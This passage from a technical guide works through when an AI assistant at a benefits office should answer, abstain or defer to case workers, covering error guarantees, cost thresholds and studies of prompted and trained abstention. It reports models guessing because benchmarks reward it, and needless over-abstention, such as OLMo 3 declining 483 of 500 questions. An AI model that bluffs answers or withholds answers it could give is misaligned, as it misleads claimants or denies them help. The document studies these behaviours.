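A day at the benefits office shows how much the guarantees differ. Of the 200 questions, 20 are unanswerable, and the assistant would answer 150 of the others correctly and 30 incorrectly. Its rule allows 121 of the correct answers, 6 of the incorrect ones, and answers to 8 of the unanswerable questions, so 14 of the 135 answers it gives are wrong.

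| Work | Rate with a guaranteed limit | Rate at the office | How the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen; Dong and Shinnou | Wrong answers as a share of the questions answered | 14 of 135, or 10.4% | With a chosen confidence, such as 95% |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 14 of 200, or 7% | On average over calibration sets, in the basic version |
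| Wagner | Answers given as a share of the unanswerable questions | 8 of 20, or 40% | With 90% confidence, together with the limit below |
| Wagner | Answers given as a share of the answerable questions that the model gets wrong | 6 of 30, or 20% | With 90% confidence, together with the limit above |

If these are the true long-run rates, the assistant meets a 10% limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions, but not as a share of the questions it answers. It also answers far more of the unanswerable questions than Wagner's 15% would allow. Before the office accepts a supplier's guarantee of "10% errors", it should find out what the 10% is a share of.

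### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees hold only if new questions resemble the calibration set. The old and new questions must be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Shen violated this assumption by carrying thresholds over from science questions to questions about misconceptions. The benefits office could violate it without noticing. If it builds its calibration set from questions that claimants once sent to case workers, the set may contain too many hard ones. If an earnings limit changes in April, the marks on last year's answers are out of date, and no statistical correction can fix a bound computed from them. Ten questions from one worried claimant also provide less evidence than ten from different people, though the formula counts them the same.

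The guarantees also depend on how the calibration answers are marked. Dong and Shinnou counted an answer to a trivia question as right if a program rated its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or higher, so their bound limits the share of answers that this program marks as wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked their marking methods by hand on 100 answers to the timetable puzzles and found that a common measure of word overlap misjudged 45. They switched to a language model that rated similarity, set its cut-off so that it misjudged only 4, and allowed for a true error rate up to five percentage points above the measured one.

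Even when answers are graded without error and the calibration questions resemble those the assistant will receive, a guarantee on the overall error rate can hide a high rate for one kind of question. Suppose the assistant answers 150 questions and gets 12 wrong, a selective risk of 8%. If 130 questions were about housing, with 4 errors, and 20 were about childcare, with 8, the error rates are 3% for housing and 40% for childcare. The overall guarantee would still be valid, but it would not protect parents asking about childcare. Error rates could also differ between short and long answers, which matters when the uncertainty score depends on length.

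To protect the parents, the office has to name the groups in advance and certify each one separately, which takes far more data. With one threshold and no errors, 29 answers are enough to certify an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence. With five subjects and 20 candidate thresholds for each, the office has to divide $\delta$ by 100 for all the certificates to hold at once. Each subject then needs 73 answers with no errors, or 365 in total, not counting the answers that the threshold rejects.

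Wagner's results show the same difficulty. Each of his certification sets contained only 18 to 22 wrong answers to answerable questions, and he could not certify any model at a limit below 50% for that kind of error. When he repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits per model, it issued a certificate on 68 splits for Llama-3.1-8B but on only 18 for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. The certificates it did issue were reliable. On the held-out questions, error rates never exceeded the limit for unanswerable questions, and they exceeded the limit for wrong answers in at most 5.6% of cases for any model.

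A guarantee for a single group can also remove most of the coverage. On the Reddit questions, Wagner certified for four of the five models that at most 15% of the questions with false assumptions would get an answer. To meet that limit, those models could answer only 9% to 25% of the sound questions. The probe had an AUROC of about 0.7, so a threshold strict enough to block most questions with false assumptions also blocked most of the sound ones. The office should write down its limit before it looks at the results, because Wagner warns that trying several limits and announcing one that happened to pass voids the guarantee.

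## Deciding when a human should take over

In the example for Chow's rule, withholding an answer always counted as 2 hours. That figure left out the case workers' mistakes and the limits on their time, which both affect which questions the assistant should pass to them.

### Adding the human's mistakes to the cost rule

Suppose a case worker gets 5% of her questions wrong and each question uses up 2 hours, counting her own time and the claimant's wait. A wrong answer takes 20 hours to sort out, whoever gave it. Deferring therefore has an expected cost of 2 + 20 × 0.05 = 3 hours. Giving an answer that has a probability $p$ of being right still costs $20(1-p)$ hours on average, so the assistant should answer when

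$$20(1-p) \le 3, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \ge 0.85.$$

For a human error rate $e$, a review cost $r$ and an error cost $C$, the same steps give

$$p \ge 1 - e - \frac{r}{C}.$$

Because the case worker also makes mistakes, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses the same form for the penalty for deferring, a weight times the expert's error plus a fixed amount.

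| Situation | Human error rate | Review cost | Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case worker is never wrong | 0% | 2 | 20 | 0.90 |
| The case worker is sometimes wrong | 5% | 2 | 20 | 0.85 |
| The rule is new and case workers often misread it | 20% | 2 | 20 | 0.70 |
| The case worker has to read a long file first | 5% | 6 | 20 | 0.65 |
| A wrong answer could lose the claimant her home | 5% | 2 | 100 | 0.93 |

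The threshold in the last row was 0.98 before accounting for human error. If the case worker is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold can't exceed 0.95, however harmful a wrong answer would be. When the assistant is 97% likely to be right about an eviction, deferring to the case worker makes a wrong answer more likely.

The figure for abstaining needs the same correction, because the claimant may get a wrong answer elsewhere. If she asks a neighbour who is wrong 30% of the time, the expected loss from abstaining is 2 + 6 = 8 hours, and deferring is much better. If the office can point her to an official page that misleads 2% of its readers, the expected loss falls to 2.4 hours. Abstaining is then better than deferring, and the case worker is free to help someone else.

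The 5% has to be the human error rate on the questions the assistant would defer. These are likely to be harder than average, so the error rate across the case workers' whole caseload will probably underestimate it.

### When the reviewers are full

A larger office might get 1,000 questions a day and have case workers who can take 100 of them. The losses below are in hours per question.

| Chance that the assistant is right | Questions a day | Cost of answering | Cost of deferring |
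|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 600 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 10 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.85 the assistant would defer 200 questions a day, twice as many as the case workers can take. If the office keeps that threshold, the backlog grows by 100 cases every working day. After ten working days a new case waits ten days, and the estimate of 2 hours for a review is no longer true.

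The office does better if it lowers the threshold until only 100 questions fall below it, which here means any value between 0.70 and 0.80. The assistant then answers the 100 questions at 0.80 itself, although deferring them would be better if the case workers had capacity. The expected total is 1,340 hours a day, compared with 1,240 with unlimited reviewers. If the case workers instead took the first 100 of the 200 deferred questions to arrive, whatever their scores, and the assistant answered the rest, the total would be about 1,520 hours. A good score is therefore more useful when reviewers are scarce.

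With these figures, one more case worker slot would go to a question at 0.80 and save an hour, while one fewer would send a question at 0.70 back to the assistant and lose 3 hours. In practice, questions arrive through the day, so the office can't sort them all first. It has to set the threshold based on past days and leave some spare capacity for busy ones.

The office also has to use some of the slots to mark the assistant's answers, or it won't know whether its threshold still works. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses such expert evaluations to choose the rule for releasing answers or escalating them to experts. It controls the error rate among the released answers and derives a lower bound on the human effort needed to do so.

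### Learning to defer

The cost rule so far uses one human error rate for every question. If case workers are good at some subjects and bad at others, a threshold on the assistant's uncertainty can send them the wrong questions.

Suppose 100 questions are about housing and 100 are about foreign income, and the case workers can take 100 of the 200. The assistant answers 80% of the housing questions correctly, and the case workers 98%. The assistant answers 70% of the foreign income questions correctly, and the case workers 60%.

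| Who takes what | Wrong answers on housing | Wrong answers on foreign income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers everything | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Case workers take the questions on which the assistant is less sure | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Case workers take the questions on which they do better | 2 | 30 | 32 |

Deferring on uncertainty alone does worse here than not deferring at all, even though the assistant's probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

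Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* to address this problem. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognizing the unpigmented kind. An ordinary reject option would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. They trained the model and its deferral rule to minimize the loss of the whole system, counting the human's loss on each deferred case. If the human's loss is the same on every case, it acts as the fixed rejection penalty in Chow's rule.

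Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a system for a task with a fixed list of labels. Each training record has three parts: the input $x$, the right label $y$ and the label $m$ that the human gave. The network has one output for each label and one extra output for "defer". All the outputs are positive and add up to 1, and training minimizes

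$$L = -\log q_y(x) - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

The first term falls as the network puts more weight on the right label. The second falls as it puts more weight on deferring, but it counts only for records on which the human was right. The loss is lowest when

$$q_y(x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 + P(\text{human right} \mid x)}, \qquad q_{\text{defer}}(x) = \frac{P(\text{human right} \mid x)}{1 + P(\text{human right} \mid x)}.$$

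The two denominators are equal, so a system that chooses the largest output defers whenever the human is more likely to be right than the model's best label. If the best label has a 0.6 chance of being right and the human has a 0.9 chance, the outputs are 0.32 and 0.47, so the system defers. The office can also add a review cost that depends on the question.

A simpler method trains the model on its own, trains a second model to predict whether the human will be right, and compares the two models' confidence. It also accounts for the human's strengths, but the first model can't specialize in the cases that the human handles badly. Mozannar and Sontag tested both methods on small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert who was perfect on some categories and guessed on the others. Joint training raised the system's accuracy by about one percentage point on average. With only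 2,000 training examples and an expert who knew five categories, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the simpler method.

In another test, they simulated the expert by drawing from labels that real people had given to the photographs. Joint training reached 96.3% and the simpler method 95.1%, but the jointly trained system deferred 48% of the photographs and the simpler one 21%, so an office that is short of reviewers might prefer the simpler method. It may have to use that method anyway, because the benefits assistant writes free text instead of picking a label, and an office that rents its model usually can't retrain it. Such an office can still train a predictor of the case workers' errors.

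Most of the evidence that learning to defer adapts to human weaknesses comes from simulated humans. Madras and colleagues used records of criminal defendants and of patients, with a second model standing in for the human decision-maker. In one test they reversed 30% of the second model's decisions about younger defendants. The trained system deferred fewer cases about younger defendants to that model, and the best combinations of the system's own model and the simulated human were more accurate than either alone.

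Deferral can also change which groups are most affected by errors. Mozannar and Sontag had a classifier and a simulated expert sort tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and compared how often each wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The difference between the two rates was 0.226 for the classifier, 0.03 for the expert, and 0.449 when the simpler method decided which of them handled each tweet. Joint training did not do significantly better. The benefits office should therefore compare error rates between groups of claimants for the combined system, as well as for the assistant and the case workers separately.

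The drawback of learning to defer is that the office needs a case worker's answer to every training question and an independent finding of what the right answer was. Past deferrals aren't enough because they cover only questions on which the assistant was unsure. With 100 slots a day, collecting 2,000 new records would take all the case workers' time for twenty working days, and their answers would still need to be checked.

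There are ways to collect fewer human labels. In the photograph test with human labels, Mozannar and Sontag had them for only about 5,000 training images, so they trained a model to predict the human's errors and used it to fill in the other 50,000. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling records from many decision-makers, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes. But a new assistant, a change of staff or a new earnings limit can make the records out of date. Shen chose a plain threshold partly because learning to defer needs expert labels and retraining. Researchers are still working on both problems, as in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026). *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for missing expert labels that also controls how much work each expert gets.

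### Studies with real people

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested deferral with more than 420 people recruited online. The questions covered general knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception. The model, GPT-5-mini, answered each question 20 times, and its confidence score was the average confidence it stated when giving its most common answer. Xu and colleagues calibrated the model's and the people's confidence, chose thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the rest.

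The model alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. Combining the two by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model alone. Perfect routing would have gained 8.9 points, because the people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. But the model's confidence was about as high on its wrong answers as on its right ones, and the routing rules could not identify those questions.

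Unaided people did worse than the model even on the questions where it was least confident. The model was right on 37.7% of these questions and people on 28.4%, so deferring all of them would have lowered accuracy. The participants were members of the public, and some of the questions came from tests of graduate-level science. Trained case workers answering questions about their own rules should do better, but the office should check this before relying on it.

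The result was more favourable in breast screening, where the humans were specialists. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from an association of radiologists, describes a Dutch study of 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women. An image-reading model estimated the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. When the uncertainty was low, the model's estimate alone determined whether the woman would be called back for more tests. Otherwise two radiologists read the images, as is standard in the Netherlands. The researchers chose the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested them on the other half.

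| | Two radiologists read everything | Radiologists read only the uncertain examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reading workload | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women called back, per 1,000 examinations | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected, per 1,000 examinations | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The model was worse at detecting cancer on examinations it scored as uncertain, with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.96 on those it scored as certain. On the examinations it scored as certain, it found 85.4% of the cancers, while two radiologists found 88.9%. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result.

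These results come from replaying examinations that radiologists read between 2003 and 2018, when easy and uncertain cases were mixed together. A radiologist who sees only the uncertain ones might tire sooner or become more suspicious, which a replay can't show. Sarah Verboom, who led the work, says this needs further research, ideally a prospective trial. She told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would probably differ in countries like the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each examination. In the cost rule, using a single reader would lower the cost of review and probably raise the human error rate.

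### Showing the model's answer to the reviewer

The case worker could work faster if she saw the assistant's draft, but the draft may also influence her. Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where it was least confident. The people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. A reviewer's job is to catch wrong answers, but the display mostly helped people accept right ones. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were correct and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where the model was wrong.

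They also tried splitting each question into parts and asking people about the parts on which the model's confidence was below 0.8. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 points on fact-finding questions. It made no difference to detecting deception, perhaps because the parts concerned what was said in a conversation instead of whether someone was being deceptive. The method could suit a claim with separate questions about income, rent and household, since the case worker would check only the parts on which the model's confidence was low.

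*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who made an initial guess and could then switch to an answer from an AI model. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both of the AI responses they were offered. Even highly confident people kept their own answer only 38.1% of the time. Following the AI was usually sensible, because people alone answered little more than a third of the questions correctly, while the human-AI teams answered 81.7% correctly. But some people gave up a right answer for a wrong one, and a case worker who knows the rules better than the assistant could lose more right answers this way.

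This influence belongs in the cost rule. Take questions on which 40% of the assistant's drafts are wrong, and suppose that the case worker accepts 30% of the wrong drafts and spoils 1% of the right ones. Her error rate is then

$$0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times 0.01 = 0.126.$$

Deferring takes about 4.5 hours instead of 3, unless the draft also saves her time. The office could have case workers record their own answer before they see the draft. They could still switch afterward, but the office could measure how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one. It would also collect the independent human answers required for learning to defer.

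### Agents that act in many steps

An agent might handle the claimant's new job by reading her record, looking up the earnings rule, changing the record and stopping a payment. The office has to decide at which of these steps a person should intervene, and a mistake at one step can cause mistakes in later ones.

In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) built an agent in which a small model handles most steps and defers the others to a large one. At each step, the small model writes out its reasoning and then chooses an action from a list of commands. To find out where to compute the uncertainty score, they recorded 2,411 steps of household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and had GPT-5.2 mark each step as useful or not.

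| Score | AUROC on the action | AUROC on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Sequence probability | 0.704 | 0.682 |
| Per-token average | 0.684 | 0.616 |

All three scores worked better on the action than on the reasoning. The action is one line copied from a list, so its probability mostly reflects the model's choice, while the probability of the reasoning also depends on how it is worded. Scores based on repeated sampling did worse on the action than these three, with an AUROC of at most 0.671.

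Piatrashyn and colleagues used 100 practice tasks to set the threshold, choosing the value at which the agent would have called the large model about five times per task. In the test on 400 new tasks, with Qwen3-80B as the small model and the per-token average as the score, the agent deferred about 15% of its steps.

| Who chooses the actions | Share of tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 0.683 |
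| Qwen3-80B, deferring random steps to GPT-5.2 | 0.770 |
| Qwen3-80B, deferring uncertain steps to GPT-5.2 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 0.783 |

The difference between the last two rows is within the margin of error. Random deferral also produced most of the gain over the small model, so the score itself added only about four points. In a second simulation, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, deferring uncertain steps raised the small model's success rate from 0.855 to 0.950, below the 0.990 that GPT-5.2 reached alone.

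The office could reuse the choice of where to compute the score, the budget and the comparison with random deferral, but not the success rates, because *ReDAct* accepts the large model's action unconditionally and a case worker's decision may be wrong. GPT-5.2 can also start at any step and at any hour, whereas an agent that defers to a person may have to wait until the next morning. Piatrashyn and colleagues mention an earlier system by Ren and colleagues in which a robot asks a human for help, but that human is also assumed to be always right.

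The timing of the calls would also be a problem. In the household tasks they came mostly at late steps, because the small model became more uncertain the further it went down a failing path. A large model can read the whole history in seconds for a small extra charge, but a case worker who gets the case at step 40 has to read the first 39 steps, and the agent may already have stopped the payment. The number of calls was also hard to predict. The agent made about 3.6 per task instead of the planned five, because the large model's actions changed the situations the small model faced afterwards. An office that plans its staffing from practice runs could be wrong by a similar amount.

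The scores for single steps aren't enough to calculate the chance that a whole task is right. If each of ten steps has a 0.98 chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is $0.98^{10}$, or about 0.82. But each step builds on the agent's earlier output, so errors tend to occur together. The share of tasks free of errors would be 98% if all the errors fell in the same 2% of tasks, but only 80% if no task had more than one error. Every step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases. Lin and colleagues make the same point with a different counterexample, and they found that averaging over all steps can hide overconfidence that appears only late in a task. The office should therefore check calibration separately at early and late steps.

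Lin and colleagues also argue that whether to intervene should depend more on whether stepping in now would change the outcome than on how likely the task is to fail. If the agent looks up the wrong page, it can look again, and a human review would take longer than correcting the mistake. If the agent is about to stop a payment, a person can still step in and prevent the harm.

At that point the office may want approval instead of a takeover. In a takeover the case worker's judgement replaces the agent's, but if she only approves the action, a mistake gets through only when the agent makes it and she misses it. Suppose she catches a share $s$ of the agent's wrong actions and rarely blocks a right one. Asking for approval is then worthwhile when

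$$s\,C\,(1-p) > r.$$

Suppose wrongly stopping the payment would lose 100 hours, and a reviewer takes half an hour to check the decision and catches 70% of mistakes. Asking for approval is then worthwhile whenever the agent's probability of being right, $p$, is below about 0.993. With the same figures and a human error rate of 5%, the takeover rule would hand the task to a human only when $p$ is below 0.945. At 0.98, the agent should therefore keep the task but ask for approval before it stops the payment. If it asked for approval at every step of a ten-step task, 100 review slots a day would cover only ten tasks.

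## Models that are told or trained to abstain by themselves

In the rules described so far, the assistant drafts an answer, a separate program scores it, and the office's threshold determines whether the claimant sees it. The office could instead let the model decide, either by adding an instruction such as "If you are less than 90% sure, say that you don't know" or by training the model to abstain. Neither method needs a scoring program. But an instruction only works if the model follows it, and the tests that developers use to compare models mostly reward guessing.

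### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination partly to how benchmarks score answers. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to keep the models that guess.

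Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, "I don't know" could still score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some made-up facts could score 5 or 6.

A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

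| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no scoring rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

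The table also allows a rough estimate of how many of GPT-5-mini's abstentions were needless. Forcing it to guess produced answers to about another 62% of the questions, but raised the share answered correctly by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, about one in eleven of the withheld answers would have been right. The abstentions were therefore well targeted, but they still withheld about a quarter of the right answers it could have given. When allowed to abstain, it was wrong on 57% of the questions it did answer, so its answers were unreliable even though it abstained often.

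Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy under common scoring rules, but not how much of today's guessing those rules cause. They also trace errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

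### A penalty for wrong answers

A scoring rule can make abstaining worthwhile by taking points off for errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. Answering has an expected score of $p - L(1-p)$, which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold $t$, set the right-hand side equal to $t$ and solve for the penalty:

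$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$. An answer with a 0.75 chance of being right then has an expected score of $0.75 - 3 \times 0.25 = 0$, the same as abstaining. At 0.80 the expected score is 0.2, and at 0.60 it is −0.6. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two thirds.)

This is Chow's rule with points instead of hours. For the rent question, a right answer saves 2 hours compared with abstaining, and a wrong answer loses 18 hours compared with abstaining. The ratio of the loss to the saving is 9, which is the penalty for a threshold of 0.9.

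An equivalent rule gives 1 point for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing the result by $1-t$ gives the scores in the penalty version, so the same decisions are best under both rules.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some school examinations use. Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties to the main benchmarks and stating the rule in each question, because a model can't adjust to a penalty it isn't told about. At least one developer now reports a penalized score. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests, includes a "net score" that counts 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. That corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, so a model that scored well by following the rule exactly would still answer far too often for an office that needs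 a threshold of 0.9.

Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to test how stating the rule affects four leading models of 2025. They also tried a check in which the model answers twice and judges whether the two answers agree, and the system replies "I don't know" if they don't. The scores below are the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so a model that always abstains would get 0.

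| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and adding the check helped further. But when no rule was stated, the check lowered all four models' accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to 14%. A benchmark that counts only right answers would therefore rank GPT-5 lower with the check, even though the check made it safer.

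The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but they did not abstain enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve decisions with a longer prompt. The prompt asks the model to state its confidence, gives the score for each outcome, and adds five principles about honesty and evidence, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining earns 0.4. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when $p - (1-p) > 0.4$, or $p > 0.7$.

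A model can lower the error rate among its answers by abstaining more often, even if it also withholds many right answers. Zong and colleagues therefore also measured this loss, by going back and making the model guess whenever it had abstained. The table shows the results on PopQA, which contains many questions about little-known people and things. They set the threshold on stated confidence so that the model answered as many questions with it as with I-CALM.

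| Model | Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Share of its right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | Threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 70.4% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
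| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Threshold on stated confidence | 70.6% | 33.0% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 0.2% | 12.1% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Threshold on stated confidence | 44.7% | 57.1% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 19.5% |

An office would probably start with a plain instruction to abstain, but its effect varied enormously. Llama 3 8B stopped answering almost entirely. I-CALM avoided this problem. Compared with an external threshold on uncertainty scores, it did clearly better on Llama, slightly better on Gemini and slightly worse on GPT-5 mini.

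None of the three models followed the payoffs closely. If a model answered only when its chance of being right was above 0.7, more than 70% of its answers should have been right. Under I-CALM, 64.5%, 67.8% and 48.5% were. The average payoffs work out at about 0.34, 0.37 and 0.21 points per question, all less than the 0.4 a model would get by abstaining every time.

In a separate test on GPT-5 mini, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have made the model answer only when it was more than 99% sure, but its selective risk barely changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 lowered the risk to 28.5%. That reward was forty times the reward for a right answer, so the model should always have abstained, yet it still gave about two thirds of its right answers. The prompt does change the model's behaviour, but the model doesn't appear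 to be calculating with the numbers in it.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separates the effect of the threshold from the effect of the prompt's wording. The main experiment used twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three training stages of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Each version answered short factual questions under a rule that told it to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a stated threshold $t$, and that gave $t$ points for abstaining. In half of the conditions, Moon added one line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

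At $t = 0.75$, the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Changing the threshold had almost no effect, including in larger models.

| Abstention rate | Rule only, $t = 0.5$ | Rule only, $t = 0.9$ | With the extra line, $t = 0.5$ | With the extra line, $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the twelve versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |
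| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

With the rule alone, the twelve versions abstained *less* when the rule was stricter. Some decisions also contradicted each other. If a model declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure, it should not answer the same question when it needs to be 90% sure, however likely it thinks it is to be right. But one version made this kind of reversal on up to 40% of its questions. Moon acknowledges that the stated threshold might change the model's estimate of its chances, or that some reversals might be noise.

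A high abstention rate can therefore look like caution but have little to do with the threshold. With the extra line and $t = 0.5$, the released version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions. When Moon made it answer those 483, it got 32% right, so about 155 of the abstentions were needless.

The models might have ignored the threshold because they had no good estimate of their chances of being right. To test this, Moon showed each of the twelve versions one of its own answers, told it the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give that answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31. As the table shows, even those two barely changed their abstention rates when they had to judge their answers without being told the probability.

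Kalai and colleagues tested far larger models, which did respond to the threshold. Better models may follow such rules more closely, but GPT-5 mini's response to the hundredfold penalty suggests that the office should test this rather than assume it.

### Training a model to abstain

If instructions are unreliable, the office could train the behaviour into the model. The older method, R-Tuning, uses fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. The developer asks the model a large set of questions with known answers, changes the target answer to "I don't know" wherever the model was wrong, and trains it on the result. These target answers depend on the mistakes of one version of the model. A later version may answer some of the same questions correctly, and reusing the old targets would train it to withhold those answers.

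Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by scoring the model's own attempts during training. TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a set reward $r$ for abstaining. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is right, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $2p - 1 > r$, so the reward implies a threshold of $(1+r)/2$ on $p$. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* reports the coverage of separate models trained with three values of $r$.

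| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B, PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 73.9% | 20.3% | 38.2% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 72.7% | 20.1% | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 72.7% | 19.0% | 45.5% |

The implied threshold tripled, but coverage hardly changed for the two Qwen models, and Llama answered more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher. Coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. Other researchers have attributed such results to a fading training signal. For example, if a model abstains on every attempt at a question, all its attempts receive the same reward, so there is no better attempt for training to reinforce.

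Moon tried to train OLMo 3 to follow whatever threshold the prompt stated. The training examples used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and a calibrated P(True) score determined which questions to answer. The trained model answered 31% of the questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. With four thresholds in the training examples, coverage fell steadily as the threshold rose, and the model did better than always abstaining at the new thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, but not at 0.75. Training with two thresholds worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which did better than always abstaining at 0.75. These are small experiments on two models, so they don't show that such training must fail. Moon also cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models that were each trained for a single penalty did better than a threshold applied outside the model when the penalty was high.

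A developer can also train the model to state its confidence accurately, then use a threshold on that confidence to decide when to abstain. The squared-error reward described under calibration is one way to train this. Moon used a simpler method, training models with calibrated confidence figures as the target answers. It mostly failed on OLMo 3, where two of the three trained copies stated 29% for nearly every answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the stated confidence varied enough to be useful, and a threshold on it beat always abstaining at 0.75.

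### Training for accuracy and abstaining outside the model

A model trained to abstain may make fewer errors because it withholds the right questions or simply because the training taught it better answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* separates these effects by counting. If training corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones, then

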